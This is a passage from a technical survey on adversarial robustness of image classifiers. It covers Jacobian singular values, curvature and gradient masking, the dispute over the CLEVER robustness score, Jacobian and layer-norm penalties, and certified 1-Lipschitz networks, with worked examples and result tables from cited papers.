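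Among newer architectures, the closest match to the late jump comes from Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*. They attacked ViT-B on 500 ImageNet images and compared the class tokens of the clean and attacked images after each of the 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11). The cosine similarity between the tokens stayed high through layers 0 to 2, fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11. The outputs of the residual connections stayed closer to their clean versions than the outputs of the attention and fully connected branches did, as expected if the skip connections carry much of the original token forward.

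However, the attack adjusts the image over up to 2,000 steps until its final class token matches that of an image from another class, so it partly optimises for a late divergence. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a drop in similarity does not necessarily mean that the perturbation grew.

Islam and colleagues tracked an attack on ViT-B but did not track random noise. Cha and colleagues tracked only random noise, which shrank in relative terms in DeiT-S. Their noise started inside the network, while the attack on ViT-B started at the image, so the two results can't be compared directly. No one seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment on an image transformer by adding a many-step attack and random noise of equal length to the image and measuring both after every layer.

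## When does the linear approximation fail?

Singular values describe the effect of infinitesimal changes, but real perturbations are finite. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The Jacobian at the original image reliably predicts the effect of such a change only if the Jacobian stays nearly the same between the original and perturbed images.

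The predictions of Rothauge and colleagues came close to the measured changes, but only for one unit of ResNet-110 at a time.

### Smooth networks

In a network with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, the main error comes from curvature. For a single output g, such as the gap between two class scores,

g(x + d) = g(x) + ∇g · d + ½ dᵀH d + smaller terms

where ∇g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Because the curvature term grows with the square of the length of d, it can overtake the linear term. Suppose the slope along d is 1 and the curvature is 10. At a length of 0.01, curvature adds 5 per cent to the linear prediction. At 0.2 it adds 100 per cent, and at 1.74 it adds nearly nine times the prediction.

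Curvature can make a classifier much easier to fool than its gradient suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out the smallest perturbation that changes the answer of a two-class classifier whose loss is exactly quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the answer, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest perturbation has length

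( ‖∇ℓ‖ / ν ) × ( √( 1 + 2νc / ‖∇ℓ‖² ) − 1 )

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, this gives:

| Curvature ν | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

If the gradient does not point in the direction of greatest curvature, the formula gives only a lower limit. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

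### Linear regions

A ReLU network has no curvature in this sense, because the Hessian of its scores is zero wherever it exists. Its input space divides into linear regions where no ReLU switches and the linear approximation is exact. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) points out that the same holds for leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of zeroing them.

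A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b crosses zero, and an image x lies |w · x + b| / ‖w‖ from that boundary. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses such distances, across all layers, to measure a network's complexity around an input. If at most C units can switch within a ball around the image, the ball contains at most 2^C linear regions, and *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) tracks a bound of this form during training. When C is zero, linearisation is exact throughout the ball. C is unlikely to be zero in a ball the size of an adversarial attack, since the first activation map of a CIFAR-10 ResNet alone has 16,384 ReLUs, and some of them will nearly always be close to switching.

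But leaving a region need not matter much, because one switch changes a single diagonal entry in one layer's D. The approximation's error depends on how far the slope drifts from its starting value over the whole path. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) expresses the change in an output as the integral of the local slopes along the straight line from the original input to the perturbed one. If the slope is 1 for the first 30 per cent of a path of length one and 4 for the rest, the output changes by 3.1, while the Jacobian at the start predicts 1. If the path crosses a thousand regions whose slopes all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the change is within 10 per cent of that prediction.

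The number of linear regions is a poor guide to the error of the linear approximation. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) states that the maximum possible number grows exponentially with the number of layers, but it also cites a study that found relatively simple regions near the data in trained networks.

### How far linearity extends in trained classifiers

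One way to measure linearity is to compare attacks. If the loss were exactly linear over the allowed range, FGSM would find the best perturbation in one step, and further steps would gain nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack that keeps the change under the cap. With a cap of 4/255, their ResNet-18 classified this share of CIFAR-10 images correctly:

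| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning on adversarial images | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The ordinary network is far from linear at half the usual attack size, and the fine-tuned one is much closer.

The linear approximation seems to hold better in another test. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared class scores with their linear predictions along a small adversarial step and found that they stayed close, though less so in some adversarial directions. These results are compatible because a prediction along one line only requires the slope along that line to stay steady, whereas PGD can exploit a gradient that turns towards any of the other 3,071 directions.

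Tests of the linear approximation in random directions are too lenient because they understate curvature. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that decision boundaries were notably more curved in subspaces found by an adversarial search than in random ones. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to fool it, flattened the boundaries, but the effect was less pronounced in random subspaces.

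Some choices of direction make a test of local linearity nearly uninformative. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) multiplied MNIST images by 1 ± ε, for ε from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and checked whether the scores of a small ReLU network changed by the same factor. The errors were low, and the paper concludes that the network is locally linear to a certain degree. But in a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive number scales every layer by the same number. Such a network passes the test exactly for any ε up to 1, however many linear regions it has, so the test mostly measures the influence of the biases.

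### Training for linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial fine-tuning changes the curvature of the loss. They estimated the Hessian at 100 test images by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, which avoids the uninformative zeros of an exact ReLU Hessian. The ordinary network had a few large eigenvalues, and fine-tuning made them much smaller.

To find out whether the lower curvature causes the robustness, they trained networks to reduce curvature directly. Their penalty, CURE, is the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, in the direction FGSM would take. Under a 20-step attack with a cap of 8/255, ResNet-18 gave these results on CIFAR-10:

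| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |

The penalty recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on attacked images, which is good evidence that curvature matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or their choice of settings may account for the remaining gap.

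Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a measure that needs no Hessian. It is the largest error that the linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the cap:

γ = largest value of | ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ · d |

They trained wide ResNets adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8/255, and varied the number of PGD steps used to perturb the training images:

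| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 45.9% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 46.1% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 in the linear approximation is very large. Networks adversarially trained with only one or two optimisation steps had learned to resist weak attacks by making the loss curve sharply around each image. When Qin and colleagues instead penalised the approximation error, γ, again with two optimisation steps, accuracy under their strongest attack was 44.5 per cent.

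On ImageNet with a cap of 4/255, the full penalty, which also includes the change in loss predicted by the gradient, gave 47.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7 per cent for 30-step adversarial training. With a cap of 16/255, it no longer had an advantage (6.1 against 6.3 per cent).

Both measures concern the loss, which can be nonlinear in the input even when the scores are linear. Suppose a two-class network is exactly linear, and a perturbation moves the margin of the correct class from 10 to −10. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.00005 to 10, but its linear approximation at the original image gives a rise of only 0.0009. γ is therefore about 10, although the Jacobian gives the exact change in the scores. Qin and colleagues show in an appendix that the Hessian of the loss for linear scores is JᵀMJ, where J is the input-output Jacobian and M depends only on the predicted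 probabilities. Shrinking the singular values of J therefore lowers the curvature of the loss without making the network more linear.

This can't fully explain the one-step networks, because Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around one image and found a jagged surface, which linear scores cannot produce. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a gentler departure from linearity, in which the loss becomes convex around images within a few epochs of training. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the linear prediction cannot overestimate the loss there.

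### Gradient masking

A function can be flat at the image and steep close by. Take

f(x) = tanh( 100(x − 0.1) )

At x = 0, the slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the Jacobian predicts that moving to 0.2 raises the output by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the output actually goes from −1 to +1. The slope peaks at 100 when x = 0.1 and is nearly zero again at 0.2. The Jacobian at 0 is correct and passes the earlier test for coding errors, which uses ever smaller changes. Yet by every summary of its spectrum, this function would appear extremely stable.

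In classifiers, this failure is called gradient masking, where adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients are of no use for finding them. A designer can cause it on purpose or by accident, for example by adding a step that rounds the pixels. Training can also cause it, as in the one-step networks above. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and for a metric that would detect it without a custom attack for each network.

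### The dispute over CLEVER

Sampling gradients around the image as well as at it seems like a natural remedy. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a robustness score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. If g is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and another class, and L is the largest length of g's gradient within a ball of radius R around the image, no perturbation shorter than both g/L and R can make the other class score higher.

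Finding L exactly is hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating such constants is computationally hard in general. CLEVER estimates L instead:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and record the largest gradient length among them.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to the 500 values, and take its upper limit as L.

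The score estimates a lower limit and can be too high. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the length of a perturbation that an attack had already found for 15 to 25 per cent of the ImageNet images, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50, this happened for 1 to 4 per cent. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that masking could make the overestimate arbitrarily large. He put a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each pixel value to one of a fixed set of levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. With 255 steps, the staircase only reduces the pixels to 8-bit precision.

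CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. As the ramps narrow, the chance of sampling one approaches zero. But CLEVER draws 512,000 points, and each CIFAR-10 point has 3,072 pixel values that could land on a ramp, so the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in 1.6 billion of each step to go unsampled. Goodfellow also raised the practical objection that rounding can turn small gradients into zeros, as in saturated sigmoid units, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

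Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They pointed out that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids saturation there, and that its random points are likely to escape a small masked area around the image. For a step with no useful derivative, they run the step as usual in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. They tested this on a DenseNet with 121 layers and 100 ImageNet images, using the runner-up class as the target:

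| Step before the network | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Reduction to 3 bits per colour | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Masking did not inflate the score. They also stressed that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input.

The reply works for the staircase example, but only if the user knows about the masking step. Masking that a network learns has no separate step to replace, so CLEVER's score depends entirely on the random points it samples. Suppose the output is tanh(100(v · x − 0.1)) for a fixed direction v in the 3,072-dimensional input space, and the image is at x = 0. The answer flips at a distance of 0.1. In a ball of radius 0.5, a random point typically moves only 0.009 along v, and even the farthest of 512,000 points reaches only about 0.04, where the slope is around 0.004. Unless the fitted distribution extrapolated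 to a slope several hundred times larger than any sampled, CLEVER would return its maximum score of 0.5, five times the true distance. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used in their original experiments, about one point in seven would land on the steep part, and the score would be 0.01, safely below the true distance.

The estimate can also be too high. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that gives guaranteed bounds. CLEVER's estimates of L were about 1 per cent lower on average. For one ReLU network, however, CLEVER gave 127 at one training epoch and less than 4 at all the others. The guaranteed bounds showed that the outlier was wrong.

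### Checking a finite perturbation

The simplest check is to compare the predicted and measured changes at the size one cares about:

relative error = ‖ F(x + d) − F(x) − J d ‖ / ‖ F(x + d) − F(x) ‖

Checking the linear approximation for a perturbation d takes two forward passes, F(x) and F(x + d), and one product of the Jacobian with d. F should return the class scores, since the loss adds its own curvature, and d should include adversarial directions as well as random ones. Repeating the check with d half as large helps identify the cause of the error, because under mild curvature the relative error also falls by roughly half. In the tanh example, the relative error is almost exactly 100 per cent at a perturbation size of 0.2.

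If the error is large, sampling Jacobians along the path shows where the change happens. The finite change is the average of J(x + td) d over all t from 0 to 1, so its gain cannot exceed the largest singular value anywhere on the path. Evenly spaced samples, with half weight for the two ends, give these estimates for the tanh example, where the true change is 2:

| Jacobians sampled | Estimated change |
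|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 2.29 |
| 21 | 2.004 |

Too few samples can miss the steep part or give it too much weight. The measured change shows when there are enough.

Neither check helps if d comes from a masked gradient. Such a d may barely change the output, as predicted, while another perturbation of the same size changes the classification. Finding that other perturbation requires attacks that don't rely on the gradient at the image, such as PGD from several random starting points or a gradient-free method.

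Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a wide ResNet trained with CURE for gradient masking. They used SPSA, which estimates a search direction from the loss at randomly perturbed images. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent under SPSA and 41.1 per cent under PGD with 100 steps, so the gradient-based attack was stronger and there was no sign of masking. If accuracy had been much lower under SPSA than under PGD, the gradients would have been misleading, and the singular values computed from the same derivatives would have been suspect too.

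## Does lowering the singular values make a classifier more robust?

If large singular values make a classifier easy to fool, training it to have smaller ones should make it harder to fool. Experiments mostly support this when training shrinks the Jacobian at the images themselves. Shrinking the layers' weights has helped much less, and it is even possible to shrink every singular value in a network without changing how it classifies any image.

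### A penalty on the input-output Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues added this term to the training loss for each image:

(λ/2) × ( sum of the squared entries of J )

Here J is the input-output Jacobian, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in most of their experiments). The sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values of J. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, so they estimated it with random vectors, as described earlier, but with one entry per class instead of one per input value. For a random vector v of length one, a single backward pass gives vᵀJ. The squared length of vᵀJ times the number of classes equals the exact sum on average. By their variance formula, the standard deviation of one estimate can reach 122 per cent of the true value with ten classes, but errors partly cancel across images, so it falls to about 12 per cent for a batch of 100.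 Training with one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact method. It took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18.

The table gives accuracy on clean test images and the Jacobian norm, which is the square root of the sum above. Dropout is a common method that randomly switches off units during training.

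| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty cut the norm about 30-fold on both data sets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. It also made the networks more robust, but by a smaller factor. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the penalty can typically double the distance at which attacks succeed before clean accuracy falls much. On MNIST, the penalised networks did better than the others under random noise, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, they also did better under noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but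 results under PGD were mixed when the penalty was combined with adversarial training. In a single run on ImageNet, the penalised network resisted attacks better but showed no visible change under noise.

Part of the 30-fold drop probably comes from smaller scores. Suppose the correct class scores 20 higher than each of the nine others, so the cross-entropy loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing all the scores by 2.5 raises the loss only to 0.003, but it shrinks a Jacobian norm of 32.9 to 13.2, which lowers the penalty from 5.4 to 0.87. Training can therefore remove most of the penalty by scaling down the scores, which changes no predictions and makes no image harder to attack.

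The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The Carlini-Wagner attack never fooled the ResNet-18 on some CIFAR-10 images, even though a successful change always exists, because any image can be turned into an image of another class. Hoffman and colleagues say that they did not tune the attack carefully. They also claim that the penalty alone outperforms adversarial training on MNIST, but they compared it with a weak version of adversarial training, which used one-step FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel. The PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, more than 12 times as large.

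### A penalty on each layer

According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio proposed a penalty on the whole Jacobian in 2014 but penalised each layer's Jacobian separately to reduce computation. Later researchers reported that the layerwise penalty lowered accuracy on clean images and added little robustness.

Yoshida and Miyato's penalty of 2017 does not depend on the images at all. As Roth and colleagues describe it, it adds to the loss

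(λ/2) × ( w₁² + w₂² + … )

where wₖ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix of layer k. Shrinking these values shrinks the product bound on the whole network's gain. One round of power iteration per training step is usually enough to track them.

Roth and colleagues compared this penalty with two methods that use the training images. One penalises the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image, and the other is adversarial training with a many-step attack. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and set the strength of each penalty so that the regularised networks all had the same accuracy on clean images. The attacks had ten steps and were just strong enough to fool the ordinary network on almost every image.

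| Training | Singular values at test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Large | Very low |
| Penalty on layer norms | Almost the same as ordinary | Not much better |
| Penalty on the Jacobian at each image | Much smaller | Much higher |
| Adversarial training | Much smaller | Much higher, and about equal to the row above |

The conclusions did not change under attacks with more steps, and a wide ResNet gave the same pattern. Using ten rounds of power iteration per step instead of one did not help the layer-norm penalty.

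Lowering an upper bound on the Jacobian's singular values can fail to make a classifier more robust, and one proposed explanation is that the bound constrains the network in the wrong places. The ideal robust classifier is almost constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. A bound that holds for every possible input depends mostly on those sharp changes, so lowering it mainly constrains the network in regions that contain no images. Batch normalisation may be another reason. It divides each channel by its standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it, so training can shrink that convolution's singular values without changing what the network computes.

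### Adversarial training as a penalty on gain

Roth and colleagues also proved that a form of adversarial training is the same thing as a penalty on the Jacobian. Suppose training adds to the loss the largest change in the scores that any perturbation of length at most ε can cause. If the whole ball of perturbations lies inside one linear region, the change in the scores is exactly J d, and the largest value of its length is

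ε × s₁(J)

To first order, training against the worst perturbation within a limit on Euclidean length amounts to adding a multiple of s₁, the Jacobian's largest singular value, to the loss. If the limit applies to the change in each pixel instead, the quantity added is a multiple of the largest output change per unit of that limit.

The theorem holds under the same conditions that make a many-step attack equivalent to power iteration. Common adversarial training does not meet these conditions, because it uses the cross-entropy loss and its perturbations cross many linear regions. But the equivalence seems to hold approximately, because adversarial training makes the network more linear. In the adversarially trained seven-layer network, the linear approximation stayed accurate up to about the size of the perturbations used in training, even in adversarial directions. The ordinary network had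 much larger singular values a short distance from each image than at the image itself.

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect on those around random points in the input space. They estimated the size of the regions by adding noise and counting how many ReLUs stayed in the same state.

A penalty on all the singular values, like that of Hoffman and colleagues, probably works less well against many-step attacks than a penalty on only the largest, s₁. With ten classes the difference can't be very large. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm lies between s₁ and √10 × s₁, so keeping it below 4 also keeps s₁ below 4. With 1,000 classes the norm can be as large as about 32 × s₁, and much of the effect of penalizing it may fall on directions that an attacker would not use.

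### What shrinking does to training

Adversarial training also reduces how well the network can learn. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) analysed it for very wide networks with random weights, measuring damage by the distance between clean and perturbed scores, as in the theorem above. They prove that adversarial training shrinks the weights faster than ordinary weight decay does.

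The shrinkage is a problem for deep networks without skip connections. In such a network with ReLUs, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by half the scaled weight variance (the variance times the width). The gradient keeps its size if the scaled variance is 2. If training lowers the scaled variance to 1.8, the factor is 0.9 per layer, and after 50 layers the mean squared gradient is 0.5 per cent of its starting value. Kumano and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow networks of this kind cannot be trained adversarially, even with careful starting weights. Networks with skip connections can be, because the identity connection in each unit carries the gradient back even when the branches are weak.

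Width also matters. They measure a network's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent, with a quantity called the Fisher–Rao norm. For a network with K layers of width n after training time t, it is proportional to

K − tK²/n

up to constants. The share of capacity lost is therefore proportional to tK/n: a network ten times as deep loses ten times the share, and one ten times as wide loses a tenth of it. The theory covers only the start of training, but in their experiments width also had a strong effect on robustness after full training. This fits the common observation that robust classifiers need to be larger than ordinary ones.

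### Margin divided by gain

The singular values of the input-output Jacobian do not by themselves determine whether a classifier is robust. Scaling up all the class scores raises the singular values and the margin by the same factor, so the image stays the same distance from the decision boundary.

The certificate in Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, combines the two quantities. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the scores. For a change d to the image:

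1. The vector of scores moves by at most L‖d‖.
2. The gap between two scores moves by at most √2 times that. The worst case is that one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, so that each accounts for half of the squared length.
3. The prediction cannot change until the gap reaches zero.

No change shorter than

margin / (√2 L)

can therefore alter the predicted class. An image with a margin of 2 in a network with L = 1 is safe from every change shorter than 1.41. If the scores grow tenfold, the margin is 20, L is 10 and the radius is still 1.41.

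The certificate requires the Lipschitz constant L. The largest singular value at the image can't replace L because the network may be much steeper nearby, as with gradient masking. The product of the layers' norms is a valid upper bound on L, but for AlexNet it would give a certified radius of only 0.000009 for an image with a margin of 10.

For the same reason, the count of unstable directions is not a valid test of robustness. Dividing each layer's weights in a plain ReLU network by their largest singular value, and adjusting the biases to match, scales each activation map by a constant and the class scores by the product of all the factors. The predictions stay the same, so the same adversarial perturbations still work. But no layer now has a singular value above one at any image, so the count is zero everywhere.

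### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A certificate is useful only if L is small and the margins are large. A 1-Lipschitz network guarantees the first by construction: if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. ReLUs already have this property, so only the layers with weights need attention. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by how they impose the limit:

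- **A penalty in the loss.** Parseval networks, by Cissé and colleagues, penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity, which pushes all the singular values of the weight matrix W towards one. The values only come close to one, so there is no strict guarantee.
- **A formula for the weights.** Training adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a weight matrix whose singular values are at most one. The simplest formula divides the matrix by its largest singular value.
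- **A restricted training step.** The weights start as an orthogonal matrix, and each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line.

Power iteration never overestimates the largest singular value, so dividing a layer's weights by the estimate can leave their largest singular value above 1. If the estimate is 1 per cent too low in each of 50 layers, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.65.

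Some of these layers are residual. One, known as CPL, computes

output = x − (2/‖W‖²) × Wᵀ ReLU( Wx + b )

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW, with D the diagonal matrix of the ReLU's derivatives. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and no singular value exceeds one. In an ordinary residual unit, the branch can push the output further along the direction of the input change. Here the branch can only oppose the skip connection, and the factor of 2 keeps it from overshooting by too much.

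Without a loss that encourages large margins, such a network's certificates are correct but close to zero. One remedy is a hinge loss, which for L = 1 is the amount by which the margin falls short of √2 × ε, where ε is the target radius. Another is to subtract a constant from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by more than the constant.

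The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists results for two earlier designs, AOL from 2022 and SLL from 2023, which both use formulas for the weights. The radii are Euclidean lengths, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
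|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| SLL, CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |

*LipNeXt* reports better figures than these and other earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, except for AOL's 49.0 per cent. The design uses the third method, with orthogonal matrices and a step that shifts activation maps sideways in place of learned filters. A shift only rearranges the numbers, so it does not change any vector's length. The title claims scaling to billions of parameters, but on the small CIFAR data sets, larger versions kept gaining clean accuracy while their certified accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

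These guarantees come with a large loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, over 20 points more than AOL or SLL. The certified radii are also small. A perturbation of length 0.42 spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values changes each by about 2/255, while attack tests commonly allow 8/255. However, the guarantee takes only one forward pass to compute and holds against every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented. Accuracy under known attacks can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, and Brau and colleagues note that stronger or better-tuned attacks have repeatedly weakened defences that looked effective.

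To the knowledge of Brau and colleagues, no image transformer has reached certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so designers have to replace it, for example with a scaled cosine similarity. They also have to replace layer normalisation with plain centring.

A 1-Lipschitz network works best when its gain towards the decision boundary equals the Lipschitz limit. With two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary if the gap between the scores changes at the maximum permitted rate along the shortest path to it. If the gap changes more slowly anywhere on that path, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance. Lowering the singular values so that the gain falls below the limit therefore only shrinks the certified radius.

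### Including the predicted probabilities

Another way to correct for scale is to measure how much the predicted probabilities change instead of the scores. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* does this with the matrix

Jᵀ M J,   where M = diag(p) − p pᵀ

and p is the list of predicted probabilities. This is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the image. Half of dᵀ(JᵀMJ)d approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions before and after a small change d. The paper proposes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix as a measure of sensitivity, which takes little computation because the rank is at most the number of classes. It gives the bound

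largest eigenvalue ≤ ( largest value of p_k(1 − p_k) ) × s₁(J)²

As stated, the bound is too low by up to a factor of two. For example, if the scores are the two inputs, J is the identity, and at equal probabilities the right side is 0.25 while the true eigenvalue is 0.5. Doubling the right side corrects the bound, and the paper's bound for the softmax layer includes the factor of two.

The measure still depends on the scale of the scores. Take a linear classifier with two classes, a gap between its scores of 2 and a gap gradient of length 1, then multiply the scores by a constant:

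| Scores multiplied by | Distance to the boundary | Gain of the gap | Fisher measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.0000002 |

All three classifiers agree on the label of every image. The last is the least stable by the gain but by far the most stable by the Fisher measure, because it is so confident that a small change to the image barely affects its probabilities. A network can be confident about an image that is close to a decision boundary, yet *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* treats high confidence as a sign of stability.

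The paper also ranks architectures by upper bounds on their Jacobians, from DenseNet121 (least robust) through VGG16 and ResNet18 to ViT-B-16 (most robust). It reports that measured robustness largely follows this order, but that trained weights, the data and estimation errors can all change it. The ranking is weak as theory because it comes from products of layer norms.

### When the image changes and the answer does not

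A classifier with small singular values can also fail by ignoring changes that matter, so that it keeps the old label when the image has changed to show something else. This failure is called excessive invariance.

Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and again until it looked like a 4, without changing the outputs of the first layer of a fully connected network for MNIST. The outputs of every later layer were therefore also identical for all three images. The first layer had 100 ReLU units and the images had 784 pixels, so at least 684 perpendicular directions have a singular value of zero at any image. An image can change a lot along those directions without affecting the outputs, as long as no inactive ReLU switches on.

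A wider layer limits how much an image can change without changing the outputs. With 3,500 units in the first layer, the limit depended on how many were active for a given test image. If at least 784 were active, only one image could produce the outputs. If fewer than about 720 were active, an unbounded set of images could produce them. In between, the set was bounded for some test images and unbounded for others. Where it was bounded, the active units constrained the image so closely that the possible alterations were imperceptible.

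A network can still barely respond to some large changes in an image when the ReLU is replaced with a function that never discards information. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, for example, turns zero singular values into very small ones. Behrmann and colleagues make the same point about a network that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on ImageNet. That network is invertible up to its last layer, so no two images give it the same activations there, but it responds very weakly to changes in many directions.

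Standard attack tests cannot detect when a classifier keeps its answer even though the image has changed enough that a person would label it differently, because they count an unchanged answer as correct. A certificate cannot detect this failure either. It guarantees that the answer stays the same within a radius, so if a person would label some image within that radius differently, it guarantees a mistake.

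The distance between images of different classes limits how robust a classifier can be while remaining accurate. If a classifier gives the right answer to two images from different classes, the balls around them within which its answers stay constant cannot overlap, so their radii can add up to at most the distance between the images. Two such images at a distance of 0.6 cannot both have a certified radius of 0.42. A similar limit applies when the attacker's change to each pixel is capped. If the cap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that withstands all such attacks must give every image the same answer.

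A classifier with constant scores has an input-output Jacobian whose singular values are all zero at every image. No attack can change its prediction, but it classifies one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly.
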